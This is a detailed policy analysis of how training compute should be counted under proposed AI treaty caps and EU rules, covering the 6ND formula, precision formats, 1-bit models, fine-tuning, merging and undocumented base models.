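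The AI Act adds another ambiguity, because its recital on training compute covers activities "intended to enhance" capabilities, while the Commission's rule covers compute that contributed to them. The two tests give different results if a company uses a great deal of compute on a method it hoped would help but that did nothing, or if it improves a model by accident.

### Tracing every computation

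In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes the widest count. An earlier computation counts if a different result from it could have changed the finished model's output. These computations form what Aguirre calls the "compute causal graph", and the model's training compute is their sum, including data preparation. If an AI model produced some of the inputs, the same test applies to the computations behind that model, and so on backwards. Aguirre counts doubtful cases, excluding a computation only when there is a clear reason to believe it made no difference.

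The tracing stops "where a human has provided a significant change to the input". Without a limit it would never end, since nearly all text now passes through computers. Aguirre also leaves out trial models that developers discard on human judgement. For a model trained on human-written data, the total is therefore close to the figure developers usually report. The total for a fine-tuned model includes the base model's compute, and the total for a distilled model includes the teacher's.

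It is unclear what makes a human change "significant". Correcting the spelling of a machine-written article is probably not enough, while rewriting half of it probably is. But a training set can contain trillions of tokens, so nobody can check how much a person edited each page.

The test also counts either all of a contributing model's training compute or none of it. Suppose a developer trains a small model on web pages, some of which contain unedited text from GPT-4. Different text could have produced a different model, so a literal reading of the test adds all of GPT-4's training compute to the small model's total. GPT-4 took more than 1e25 FLOP, so the small model would exceed a cap of 1e24 even without counting its own training. Aguirre's limit of 1e27 leaves more room for such additions, and he offers the method as an example of how to calculate a true total, which accountants would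 then approximate.

No party could apply the test on its own, because it requires figures from every upstream developer, and many keep them secret. Two honest parties could reach totals that differ by several orders of magnitude if only one found an earlier model. Still, the test makes it hard to hide computation by moving it to an earlier model. Casper and colleagues favour counting upstream computation for a similar reason, arguing that ambiguous accounting rules leave loopholes for developers to exploit.

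### Two projects under the four tests

The tests can give different results for the same work. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a published collection of synthetic text for training language models. SYNTH's developers logged 16,044 hours of H100 time. About 6,145 of these hours went to producing the final collection, or about 4.4e21 FLOP if the chips ran at 20% of their rated speed, and the rest went to exploratory work. The developers also made about 13,000 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to get examples for training their auxiliary models, and they could not include these calls in the chip hours.

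*Thomson* (2026) covers the adaptation of openly released models for specialist research. At one stage, the developers used a program to change a model's responses on contested political topics while preserving its abilities. The program tried 201 small edits to the parameters, scoring each one and using the scores to choose the next. The developers kept a few of the results for further training. They describe the edit as training-free.

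| Test | Making SYNTH, counted towards a model trained on it | The search through 201 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Named activities | Nothing, since training the auxiliary models would be separate runs | Arguably all of it, as a search that optimises parameters |
| Updates and model-specific inputs | Nothing, since any developer can reuse the text | Only the edits the developers kept, on a strict reading |
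| Contribution to capabilities | Nothing, since the text is public; up to 6,145 hours if it were private | The edits they kept; the others are unclear, since the search aimed to change values and preserve capabilities |
| Tracing every computation | At least 6,145 hours, plus the training of Gemini 2.5 Pro | All of it, since each result could affect the next edit |

The search probably took little compute, but the same disagreement would arise over a much larger one.

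For a treaty with a hard cap, the two questions from the JRC study are probably the best starting point, because an inspector can answer both mostly from one developer's records. The Commission's rule covers more of what makes a model capable, but under a ban each argument about whether something "contributed" could become an accusation of breach. Governments could not apply the tracing test unless companies such as Google disclosed their totals. The two questions' main weakness is that they leave out reusable generated data and most of the work of auxiliary models, so drafters would have to cover these with specific rules.

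### The 20% rule

Erben and colleagues would spare companies from recording every small job. Activities that together use less than 20% of total training compute need no detailed tracking. The company certifies that its untracked activities together fall below that share. The authority can still require it to count a particular technique if it is concerned about the risks.

The 20% figure comes from measurement error. Erben and colleagues compared two ways of estimating training compute, one from chip use and one from the model's size and data, across 23 estimates. The results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The geometric mean of two results that differ by this factor is about 18% above the lower one, which they round up to 20%. On this reasoning, leaving out less than 20% of the compute makes no more difference than the error already in the estimate.

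Measurement error can push a compute figure up or down, but leaving out small activities can only lower it. Exempting them also saves less work than it seems to, since a company has to estimate these activities before it can certify that they are small.

A developer could follow the rule and still exceed a cap of 1e24 FLOP. Suppose it itemises 9e23 FLOP and truthfully certifies that the rest is less than 20% of the total. The total could then be almost 9e23 / 0.8, or 1.125e24 FLOP. If the 20% is instead a share of the itemised figure, the total could still be almost 1.08e24 FLOP. Only an itemised figure of 8e23 FLOP or less would guarantee compliance with the cap under both readings.

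Erben and colleagues wrote the rule for a threshold that triggers notification and further checks, and such a threshold only has to be roughly right. They point out that even an estimate of 4e25 for a 2e25 run would matter little when thresholds differ by factors of ten. Even if a model's count falls below the threshold, the Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk.

Small shares of compute can also have large effects. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had further training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Some of the gain came from o1 using more compute when answering. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. If so, a developer could have left this training out of its itemised count under the 20%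 rule unless the authority asked about it.

A treaty needs a much smaller allowance. *Measuring Training Compute*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends accepting approximations that change the total by less than 5%. With that allowance, a developer that declared 9e23 could have used at most about 9.5e23, which is still legal. Drafters could also keep the 20% rule for small runs and require a full count from anyone who declares more than 8e23.

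### Whether to exempt safety training

Some training is meant to make a model safer, for example by teaching it to refuse requests for help with weapons. Counting this training towards a cap could discourage it, because developers would have less compute left for making the model more capable. To avoid this, Casper and colleagues would exempt activities done only to reduce risk, provided the developer gives a justification that others can audit. The incentive problem is worse under a cap than under the AI Act, because a company can cross the Act's threshold and accept the additional duties.

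Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training. They argue that it is often hard to tell from capability training, and that safety techniques can make a model more capable. Developers use preference training, for example, to make models both safer and more helpful. Adding it to Tülu 405B's training raised the model's average score across a set of performance tests from 58.2 to 61.2. If a treaty exempted safety training, developers would have a reason to describe as much of their work as possible that way.

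In some cases the two can be separated. The *Thomson* developers measured their model before and after they changed its values, and its average on 18 general benchmarks changed by no more than a point. But they could only establish this after the training, and the MIRI draft requires a developer to report a large run in advance, when it can describe its intentions but cannot show the effect on capabilities. The benchmarks may also miss the dangerous ability that an inspector is worried about.

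The Commission's list of exclusions does not include safety training. Its general rule covers any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so safety training counts whatever its purpose.

A treaty should count safety training too, mainly because exempting it would bring little benefit. The preference training for Tülu 405B used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the base model, so counting it would hardly discourage anyone from doing it. If safety training comes to need much more compute, drafters could give each model a small separate allowance of, say, 1e22 FLOP, and count anything beyond it towards the cap. That is twenty times what the Tülu step used, and a developer who mislabelled other training as safety work would gain extra compute equal to only 1% of the cap.

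## Counting the operations in a run

Once two governments agree which computation counts toward a run's total, they still have to work out how many operations it takes. For ordinary language-model pre-training, a short formula gives a close estimate. Disputes are more likely when only part of the model is active at a time, or when the developer uses unusually low-precision numbers.

### The 6ND rule

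A language model's parameters are arranged in large grids called matrices. To process a token, the chips multiply each parameter by a number from the previous layer and add the product to a running sum. The forward pass therefore takes two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition.

The backward pass takes about four operations per parameter per token, because the chips do two calculations that are each about the size of the forward pass. The first finds how the prediction error depends on each layer's inputs, which the chips need to continue back to the previous layer. The second finds how the error depends on each parameter, which they need to adjust that parameter. The *Rigging the Lottery* reproducibility report (2021), on models with many parameters set to zero, uses the same reasoning to calculate that training takes three times as many operations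 as a forward pass.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this estimate to compare models of different sizes, and the European Commission cites that paper for its version of the formula.

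Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × 8e9 × 1e13, or 4.8e23 FLOP. That is just under half of the MIRI draft's cap of 1e24, before any later stages, and 48 times the threshold for an advance report. The developer could pre-train on about 21 trillion tokens before reaching the cap.

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's worked examples, training a model with 2.6 billion parameters took 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in total, and used about 1.5e23 FLOP. An inspector who counted only one pass would get 9.5e20 FLOP, less than a tenth of MIRI's reporting threshold.

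N is slightly ambiguous too, because sources differ on whether it includes the embedding, the table of parameters in which a model first looks up each token. A lookup involves no multiplication. If the example model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and represents each one by 4,096 numbers (its width), the table holds about 520 million parameters. *Scaling Laws* leaves the embedding out of N. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also leaves it out, but includes the final matrix that turns the model's result into a prediction. The Commission uses the total number of parameters. Leaving out the table lowers the estimate from 4.8e23 to 4.5e23. A treaty could use the total, since the error is small and always an overcount.

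### Idle and frozen parameters

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide some of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, as does Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to estimating training compute. The MIRI draft supports the same rule, because Scher and colleagues define FLOP by the number of operations done.

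Suppose a variant of the example model has 64 billion parameters but uses 8 billion for each token. Counting active parameters still gives 4.8e23 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 3.8e24, nearly four times the cap. The Commission's formula counts all parameters, but the Commission limits it to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A developer who applied it to this variant would overcount eightfold.

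Other models have many parameters fixed at zero. Some Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications if the developer sets two of every four parameters to zero. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on non-zero parameters, which halves the example model's total to 2.4e23. But chips that don't skip the zeros still perform 4.8e23 operations, and in that case MIRI's definition supports the higher figure. The *Rigging the Lottery* reproducibility report assumes hardware that can skip zeros in any position, so its counts for such models may be well below the number of operations ordinary chips perform.

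Developers also sometimes freeze part of a model, keeping those parameters fixed while they train the rest. This is common when they add a new ability, such as reading images, to an existing model. The chips don't need to calculate how the error depends on a frozen parameter, so Erben and colleagues count four operations for it instead of six. If a developer froze 6 billion of the example model's 8 billion parameters for the whole run, the total would fall by a quarter, to 3.6e23.

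Some frozen parameters need fewer than four operations. If the frozen parameters are all in the first layers, the backward pass can stop when it reaches them, and each needs only the two operations of the forward pass. The total would then be 2.4e23. An inspector would need to know which layers the developer froze as well as how many.

### Operations the formula leaves out

The 6ND rule leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. Longer texts need more comparisons, but the number of parameters stays the same. Erben and colleagues measured this error for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model that Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. The 6ND rule gives 3.8e25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06e25, a gap of about 6%.

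Ignoring attention causes a larger error for small models, because they are narrower. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, attention adds relatively little compute as long as the model's width is greater than one twelfth of the text length. With a width of 4,096, the example model would reach that limit at about 49,000 tokens. If its developer used the same mix of text lengths as Meta, attention would add roughly a quarter to the total, bringing it to about 6e23 FLOP. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns of systematic errors if researchers ignore attention compute for small models that process long texts.

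The Commission adopted the same condition but appears to have copied it wrongly. Its footnote compares one twelfth of the text length with the number of parameters instead of the width. The example model would pass that test even with texts of a billion tokens, as would practically every language model in use. If the developer pre-trained the example model entirely on texts of 131,000 tokens, attention would take more compute than everything else combined, and the true total would be well over 1e24, but the simple rule would still give 4.8e23. That would be an unusual way to pre-train a model, but treaty drafters who borrow the Commission's formula should correct the footnote.

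Recomputation can add about as much to the count as attention does. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the count from six operations to eight and the example model's total to 6.4e23. The Commission excludes recomputation, but MIRI's definition seems to include it because the chips do perform the operations. The Commission's rule is better here because repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't make the model more capable.

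Other omissions hardly matter. Erben and colleagues leave out steps such as normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, because they make up a very small share of the total. Adjusting the parameters also takes little compute. If each adjustment takes ten operations per parameter and the developer makes one after every million tokens, it adds ten operations per parameter to the 6 million that the forward and backward passes take for those tokens. An estimate from chip-hours includes these small steps.

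### Number formats

Chips store numbers in formats of different lengths. FP32 (single precision) uses 32 bits for each number, FP16 (half precision) uses 16, and FP8 uses 8. Shorter formats hold fewer digits and a narrower range of values, but according to Erben and colleagues, halving the length typically doubles the operations a chip can perform each second. FP16 is the industry standard for training, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in FP8.

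A single run usually mixes number formats. *Training with Mixed-Precision Floating-Point Assignments* (2023) describes the usual practice, in which developers keep a master copy of the parameters in FP32 and do the forward and backward passes with copies in a shorter format. Nearly all the operations are in the shorter format.

Scher and colleagues require two counts of a run's operations, one in the format the developer used and one in FP16 "equivalent operations", and use the higher. They never define "equivalent", but their definition of an H100-equivalent offers a possible conversion. It rates a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each input, which is 16 for FP16. Applied to training, this formula would count each FP32 operation as two FP16 operations and each FP8 operation as half of one.

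Under that conversion, the rule raises the count for long formats but doesn't lower it for short ones. If the developer trained the example model entirely in FP32, its 4.8e23 operations would count as 9.6e23, just under the cap, and training on 5% more text would make the run illegal. If the developer used FP8, the equivalent figure would be 2.4e23, but the rule uses the higher number, so the count would stay at 4.8e23.

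A lawyer could propose other conversions. *Better Schedules for Low Precision Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) measures training compute in "effective" bit operations, which depend on the precision of both numbers in a multiplication. By this measure, an FP32 operation counts as four FP16 operations because both inputs are twice as long. The example model trained in FP32 would count as 1.9e24, nearly twice the cap.

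The other texts have simpler rules. Erben and colleagues and the Commission count every operation once, whatever its precision. In the 2023 compute-cap draft, Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit floating-point operations. Read literally, the definition excludes FP16 and FP8, so a modern training run would count for almost nothing. A more sensible reading converts the shorter formats by bit length, but this also gives odd results. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3e24 operations, mostly in FP8. Each FP8 operation would count as a quarter of an FP32 operation, for a total of about 7.5e23, so a model whose unconverted count exceeds the cap would be legal.

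The table shows the example model's total if the developer used a single format throughout.

| Format | MIRI draft, converting by bit length | MIRI draft, converting by the bits of both inputs | JRC study and Commission guidelines | 2023 compute-cap draft, converting by bit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 9.6e23 | 1.9e24 | 4.8e23 | 4.8e23 |
| FP16 | 4.8e23 | 4.8e23 | 4.8e23 | 2.4e23 |
| FP8 | 4.8e23 | 4.8e23 | 4.8e23 | 1.2e23 |

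Counting every operation once is the best of these rules. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations, so there is little reason to count FP32 double. Scher and colleagues could adopt this rule by deleting the clause on equivalents. They already use it in their estimate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the cap, which assumes FP8 and is correct only if each FP8 operation counts as one.

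### Models with 1-bit weights

The dispute over formats becomes much larger for models whose parameters (also called weights) take only one or two bits each. In *BitNet*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained language models from scratch with 1-bit weights. If a weight can only be plus one or minus one, multiplying by it keeps or flips the sign of the other number, so the chip could do additions alone, which take far less energy than multiplications.

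Erben and colleagues use this energy saving to adjust the 6ND rule. Drawing on the BitNet paper, they put the energy for an ordinary FP16 multiplication and addition at 7.66 picojoules and for the BitNet version at 0.20, a ratio of about 38. Dividing six by that ratio gives 0.16, so the example model's pre-training would count as 0.16 × 8e9 × 1e13, or about 1.3e22 FLOP, instead of 4.8e23. That would be about 1/78 of the cap and barely above the reporting threshold.

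This adjustment is a mistake for a cap because it measures energy, while the thresholds are in operations. If energy mattered, FP8 would deserve a discount too, but Erben and colleagues recommend counting all formats equally. They advise developers of low-bit models to calculate the operations they actually perform, which contradicts the adjustment. The adjusted count would also change with every improvement in chips or methods. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), on a later version of BitNet, estimates an energy saving of 71.4 times for matrix multiplication. At that ratio, the example model would count as 6.7e21 operations, and its developer would not have to report it.

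The adjustment also applies savings from inference to all of training. Erben and colleagues describe the 0.16 figure as an estimate of inference compute, although they derive it from the training formula. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, published two versions of their model's weights, a compact one for inference only and a 16-bit master copy for training only. During training, 1-bit weights simplify the forward pass and the half of the backward pass that carries the error from layer to layer. They don't simplify the other half, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, because neither number in those multiplications is a weight. That half alone takes 2ND, or 1.6e23 FLOP for the example model, more than twelve times the adjusted total.

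Training with 1-bit weights may not save any operations on ordinary chips. *Better Schedules for Low Precision Training of Deep Neural Networks* notes that current graphics chips do not support arbitrary precision, so its experiments imitated low precision by rounding ordinary numbers. A chip that imitates 1-bit weights this way still performs 4.8e23 full FP16 multiplications and additions for the example model.

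It is less clear how to count operations on a chip that really does replace multiplications with sign flips and whole-number additions, because these may not be floating-point operations. *BitHEP* (2025), a study of low-precision networks for particle physics, counts each kind of operation separately. One pass through a block of its largest network took 38.5 million floating-point operations in the ordinary version. The low-bit version took about 0.2 million, plus 19.3 million sign flips and 19.2 million integer operations. If every operation counts equally, the low-bit total is 38.7 million, almost the same as the ordinary one. If only floating-point operations count, the total falls by more than 99%. *BitHEP* itself counts an integer operation as a tenth of a FLOP and a sign flip as zero, which gives about 6% of the ordinary total.

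Scher and colleagues' definition covers mathematical operations in general and includes the total "in the format used", so a developer would have to argue from the name alone that integer additions do not count. The Commission's position on integer operations is less clear. It counts all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision", but the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as one that involves floating-point numbers. A company could therefore leave out a forward pass done entirely with integers. The backward pass, which makes up two thirds of the total, would still count if it used 16-bit floating-point numbers.

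| What the inspector counts | Formula | Example model with 1-bit weights | Best support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation, including sign flips | 6ND | 4.8e23 | MIRI draft |
| Only operations on floating-point numbers, with an integer forward pass | 4ND | 3.2e23 | AI Act definition |
| Energy used, at a saving of about 38 times | 0.16ND | 1.3e22 | Footnote in the JRC study |
| Only 32-bit floating-point operations | Close to zero | Close to zero | 2023 compute-cap draft, read literally |

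The choice of counting rule already matters for real models. Ma and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule counts this as 4.8e22 FLOP, so the MIRI draft would have required them to report the run in advance. Under 0.16ND the count is 1.3e21 FLOP, and they would not have had to report it. For larger models, the lower count would let developers get around the cap. A developer could do the work of an ordinary 3.75e25 FLOP run, about the size of Llama 3.1 405B's training, and declare 1e24 FLOP.

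Counting every operation in full, whatever its precision, also fits the purpose of a cap better. Ma and colleagues report that their model performs about as well as full-precision models of similar size. Wang and colleagues found that BitNet models improve with scale much as ordinary models do. These are the developers' own results, on fairly small models, but they suggest that a 1-bit model is roughly as capable as an ordinary model with the same N and D. If so, the two should have the same count.

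If a manufacturer built chips for 1-bit training, an illegal run would be easier to hide even under a face-value count, because a developer could reach the cap with less electricity and perhaps fewer chips. The MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored clusters would make this worse, because it rates chips by bit length. A chip that worked only with 1-bit numbers could perform sixteen times as many operations as an H100 and have the same rating. Drafters would have to fix that in the definition of a cluster, since no rule for counting FLOP can.

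## Adding compute spent on earlier models

The 6ND rule gives the compute for one stretch of training, but many developers start from an existing model, so the new model's abilities come partly from computation someone else did. Suppose a company downloads the example model, which took 4.8e23 FLOP to pre-train, and trains it with another 5e22 FLOP. A treaty could count only the new 5e22 FLOP. It could add the base model's compute, for a total of 5.3e23 FLOP. Or it could ignore the base model's compute and set a separate, lower cap for any training that starts from an existing model.

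The table applies these rules to models that predate the treaty. The general cap is 1e24 FLOP and the separate cap for further training is 1e23, as in the MIRI draft. The larger base model is about the size of DeepSeek-R1.

| Base model and new training | Count new compute only | Add the base model's compute | Separate cap on further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8e23 base, 5e22 new | Within (5e22) | Within (5.3e23) | Within |
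| 4.8e23 base, 3e23 new | Within (3e23) | Within (7.8e23) | Over |
| 4e24 base, 5e22 new | Within (5e22) | Over (4.05e24) | Within |
| 4e24 base, 9e23 new | Within (9e23) | Over (4.9e24) | Over |

Counting only new compute is the weakest rule. It allows the developer in the last row to take a model already trained with four times the cap and add nearly the full cap in new compute.

Adding the base model's compute fits the drafters' aims better, but it would prohibit any further training of older models that already exceed the cap. R1's total is 4e24, so even one more training step would breach a cumulative cap of 1e24. A hospital could not train the model on its own record format, nor could a developer train it to resist a newly discovered attack. The same would apply to the dozens of other models above 1e24.

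Raising the cap does not solve this, because every developer could then train new models up to the higher cap. To allow another 1e23 FLOP of training on R1, a cumulative cap would have to be at least 4.1e24 FLOP. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI that MIRI puts at about 5e24, the cap would have to be 5.1e24, and for Llama 3.1 405B about 3.8e25.

### The separate cap in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying any training of an older model as post-training, which has a separate cap of 1e23 FLOP per run regardless of the base model's size. The cap leaves room for small changes to existing models.

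A complete ban on further training would be nearly impossible to enforce, since the draft leaves small clusters unmonitored.

The MIRI cap of 1e23 FLOP is small for companies that make large models. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used 3.5e23 FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3 405B. They assume 1,000 tokens per example, which gives 2.43e15 FLOP per example under the 6ND rule, and multiply by about 9,000 training steps and a guess of 16,000 examples per step. The total is only about 1% of the model's pre-training compute, but it is three and a half times the cap, so Meta could not repeat the fine-tuning as a single run if the agreement were in force. DeepSeek's post-training of R1, at roughly 20% of a total of 4e24 FLOP, would be about eight times the cap.

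The allowance may still be large enough to add a worrying ability. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which specialised fine-tuning, using about 2% of the original training compute, raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a standard test of mathematical reasoning from 45% to 68%. For a model trained with as much compute as R1, 2% would be 8e22 FLOP, which is legal under the MIRI draft. The experiment covered one small model and one test, and a strong model would probably have less room to improve. But Erben and colleagues warn that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks, so a low cap on post-training compute can't rule out a large gain in one dangerous skill.

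The cap is also the same for every model, so it allows less additional training for larger models. The company could train the example model on about 2.1 trillion more tokens before reaching 1e23 FLOP, but could train Llama 3.1 405B on only about 41 billion more. This is defensible, since larger models are closer to having the abilities that the drafters fear.

The limit of 1e23 FLOP on further training makes less sense for small older models. If the example model, trained with 4.8e23 FLOP, predates the agreement, one more run can bring it to at most 5.8e23 FLOP, while a new model of the same size could be trained with up to 1e24. The company might do better to start again, as with a model that is half trained when the agreement takes effect. Drafters could allow an older model either 1e23 FLOP of further training or whatever remains below 1e24, whichever is greater. The example model could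 then be trained with another 5.2e23 FLOP. Someone would have to establish the base model's compute, but only if a developer claimed the larger allowance.

### Training another company's model

Under the EU's rules, how later training is counted depends on who does it. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and any later training by the same company, or on its behalf, to be part of the same model. If a company pre-trains a model with 8e24 FLOP and later adds 3e24, the model's total is 1.1e25 FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk.

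When a different company modifies a model, the Commission first asks whether that company has become the "provider", the party with legal duties for the modified model. As a guide, it becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would treat models of different sizes unequally, as the MIRI cap does.

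| Base model | Training compute | EU: modifier becomes provider above | MIRI draft: post-training run illegal above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 4.8e23 | 1.6e23 | 1e23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4e24 | 1.3e24 | 1e23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 3.8e25 | 1.3e25 | 1e23 |

The Commission acknowledges that few companies currently modify other companies' models on this scale. Even the training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 used only about a quarter to a third as much compute as training V3, so another company doing the same work might not have become a provider.

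A modifier that exceeds the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must meet the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission.

The one-third fraction determines who is responsible for a modified model. Under the Commission's annex, a model's compute includes the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer builds into it, for example by using them as a starting point. Together, these rules can give awkward results. Suppose one company trains a model with 8e24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5e24. The total is 1.05e25, above the systemic-risk threshold. But 2.5e24 is less than a third of 8e24, so the second company does not become the provider, and the first did none of the additional training. It appears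 that neither would have to notify the Commission, though the Commission could still designate the model.

If a treaty adopted the one-third rule for a ban, anyone could legally add 1.3e24 FLOP of training to R1, which is more than the MIRI draft allows for an entire new model.

It can also be unclear who modified a model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the parameters. The Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control of the parameters may be an important factor. Under a treaty, that test would usefully place the duty to count on the company that runs the chips, since a customer who sends in a file of examples may not know how many operations the training took.

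California's SB 53, a state law on the most advanced models, also seems to count compute cumulatively. A LessWrong commenter, replying to a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes its threshold as 1e26 FLOP "including fine-tuning/RLHF" (RLHF is reinforcement learning based on human ratings). This is the commenter's shorthand, not the statute's wording, and it doesn't specify whose fine-tuning counts. Suppose a large company trains a model with 9.9e25 FLOP and a start-up adds 2e24, for a total of 1.01e26. If a law counts everyone's training, the start-up has a frontier model after contributing about 2% of the compute. If it counts only the original developer's own training and fine-tuning, the model stays below the threshold. A treaty should specify whose training counts.

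### Merging models and reusing their parts

A developer can also combine existing models, for example by using ten models, each trained with 1e25 FLOP, as the experts in a single mixture-of-experts model. Adding their compute gives 1e26 FLOP, and the Commission's annex supports this figure. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 1e25 FLOP.

They argue that combining models mostly uses abilities the models already have, so adding up their training compute would overstate what the combined model can do. They cite research finding that merging two independently trained models increases capability by less than it increases compute. They also admit that a developer could exploit the maximum rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They know of no evidence that this would become common or would use compute efficiently,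 and they would reconsider the rule if developers began to do it.

Their recommendations differ for other ways of combining models, even when the original models are the same size. Each row below starts with ten models, each trained with 1e25 FLOP.

| What the developer does | Count under the JRC study |
|---|---|
| Keeps ten separate models and sends each question to the most suitable one | 1e25 for each model, with no combined total |
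| Uses the ten as experts in one model | 1e25, the largest |
| Merges ten variants that share a base of 9e24 | 1.9e25, with the base counted once |
| Joins separately trained models for text, images, sound and so on | 1e26, the sum |

A developer that wanted a low count would describe its work as falling under the second row. The second and fourth rows are especially hard to tell apart, since an expert that handles images could fit either.

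Fine-tuned variants of one base are the easiest case to settle. Suppose a company makes ten variants of the example model, training each with 5e22 FLOP on a different subject, and then merges them. Adding up every variant's full history would count the same pre-training ten times and give 5.3e24 FLOP. Counting the shared base once gives 4.8e23 plus 5e23, or 9.8e23, just under the cap. An eleventh variant would bring the total to 1.03e24, over the cap. The maximum rule would give 5.3e23 regardless of how many variants the company merged.

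Counting shared training compute only once also applies to the common practice of averaging several checkpoints from one run. Each checkpoint includes all the training of the one before it, so it adds only the compute spent since then, and the total is the same as for a run without averaging.

For a treaty, adding up the compute used to train the merged models, with shared training counted once, is better than taking the maximum. Under a ban, hiding compute might be the only way to build a larger model. With a cap of 1e24 FLOP, a developer could train ten models with 9e23 FLOP each and combine them. The maximum rule would count the result as 9e23 FLOP, although training used 9e24. A sum rule may make a merged model look more dangerous than it is, but if merging adds little capability, the developer loses little by keeping the models separate.

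The MIRI draft would probably also allow the ten-model combination, because each model comes from a legal run and combining them takes almost no compute. The lower cap would apply only if the developer then trained the models to work together and that training counted as post-training.

A developer might also copy most of R1's parameters into a larger model, add some untrained layers and train the whole thing with 9e23 FLOP. The run may be legal pre-training if this is a new model, but it is nine times the post-training cap if the model is still R1. Scher and colleagues define pre-training as the run that "initially" optimises a model's parameters, so an inspector could object that earlier training had already optimised most of them. The developer would reply that the model as a whole did not exist before the agreement.

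Drafters could close this gap with a sentence: "Training that begins with any parameters from a model created before this agreement counts as post-training." The word "any" means the rule would cover even a developer who copied only a small table of parameters. Allocating the old compute in proportion to the parameters copied would be no better, because developers train all the parts of a model together and no one can tell which operations produced which of its abilities. A small exemption, such as one for copied parts that make up less than 1% of the new model, would probably be enough.

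### When nobody knows the base model's compute

To count cumulatively, a developer needs to know the base model's training compute, but the developer may not have that figure. The company that trained the base model may keep it secret or may have closed, and old records get lost.

The developer can estimate the base model's training compute, but often only roughly. Anyone with the parameters can count them, which gives N in the 6ND rule. The number of training tokens, D, is harder to find out. The language models in the Commission's worked examples have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on between 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model of unknown origin on a number of tokens in the same range could have taken from 1.6e23 to 1.7e24 FLOP. The cap of 1e24 lies within that range, so the developer can't tell from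 this estimate whether the base model was above it.

The European Commission sets a fallback limit for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The limit is a third of 1e25, or about 3.3e24 FLOP, if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 1e23, or about 3.3e22 FLOP, for any other general-purpose model. These limits are nearly always stricter than those based on the original model's actual compute. If R1's compute were unknown, a modifier would become a provider after 3.3e22 FLOP of training instead of 1.3e24, a limit forty times lower. The fallback can be more lenient for models that the Commission classes as general-purpose or as a systemic risk although they used less compute than the usual threshold.

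This gives modifiers a good reason to ask for the original figure. The company that holds it has no comparable reason to share it.

The same fallback would have the opposite effect in a treaty with a cumulative cap, because a low assumed figure for the base model would leave more room for new training, whereas under the EU's rule it gives the modifier a low limit. If a treaty assumed 1e23 for every undocumented base model, developers would benefit from losing their records. A developer could take a base model that had really used 9e23, add another 9e23 and declare exactly 1e24, when the true total was 1.8e24.

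A treaty that caps cumulative compute would need to presume that an undocumented base model has used the whole cap unless the developer can show otherwise. This is harsh on someone who downloads an old model in good faith, so the treaty should still allow a small amount of further training. The MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 1e22 FLOP would be a suitable limit, since nobody inspects runs below it.

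The EU also puts the burden on the company to prove that its model is not among the most capable once the model's compute passes the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission is more lenient about old records. Companies that released models before August 2025 don't have to retrain them if information about the training data is missing, but they must disclose and justify the gap. A treaty could be equally lenient as long as missing records never lowered the compute count.

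Scher and colleagues avoid most of this because their cap on older models doesn't depend on what the base model used. The enforcement agency can refuse a run above 1e22 FLOP if it doesn't get enough access to the training data, so gaps in the records for the new run count against the developer. In the online version from If Anyone Builds It, however, the run goes ahead with the gaps unresolved if the authority doesn't respond within thirty days. Below 1e22, anyone who suspects a breach would have to find the evidence.

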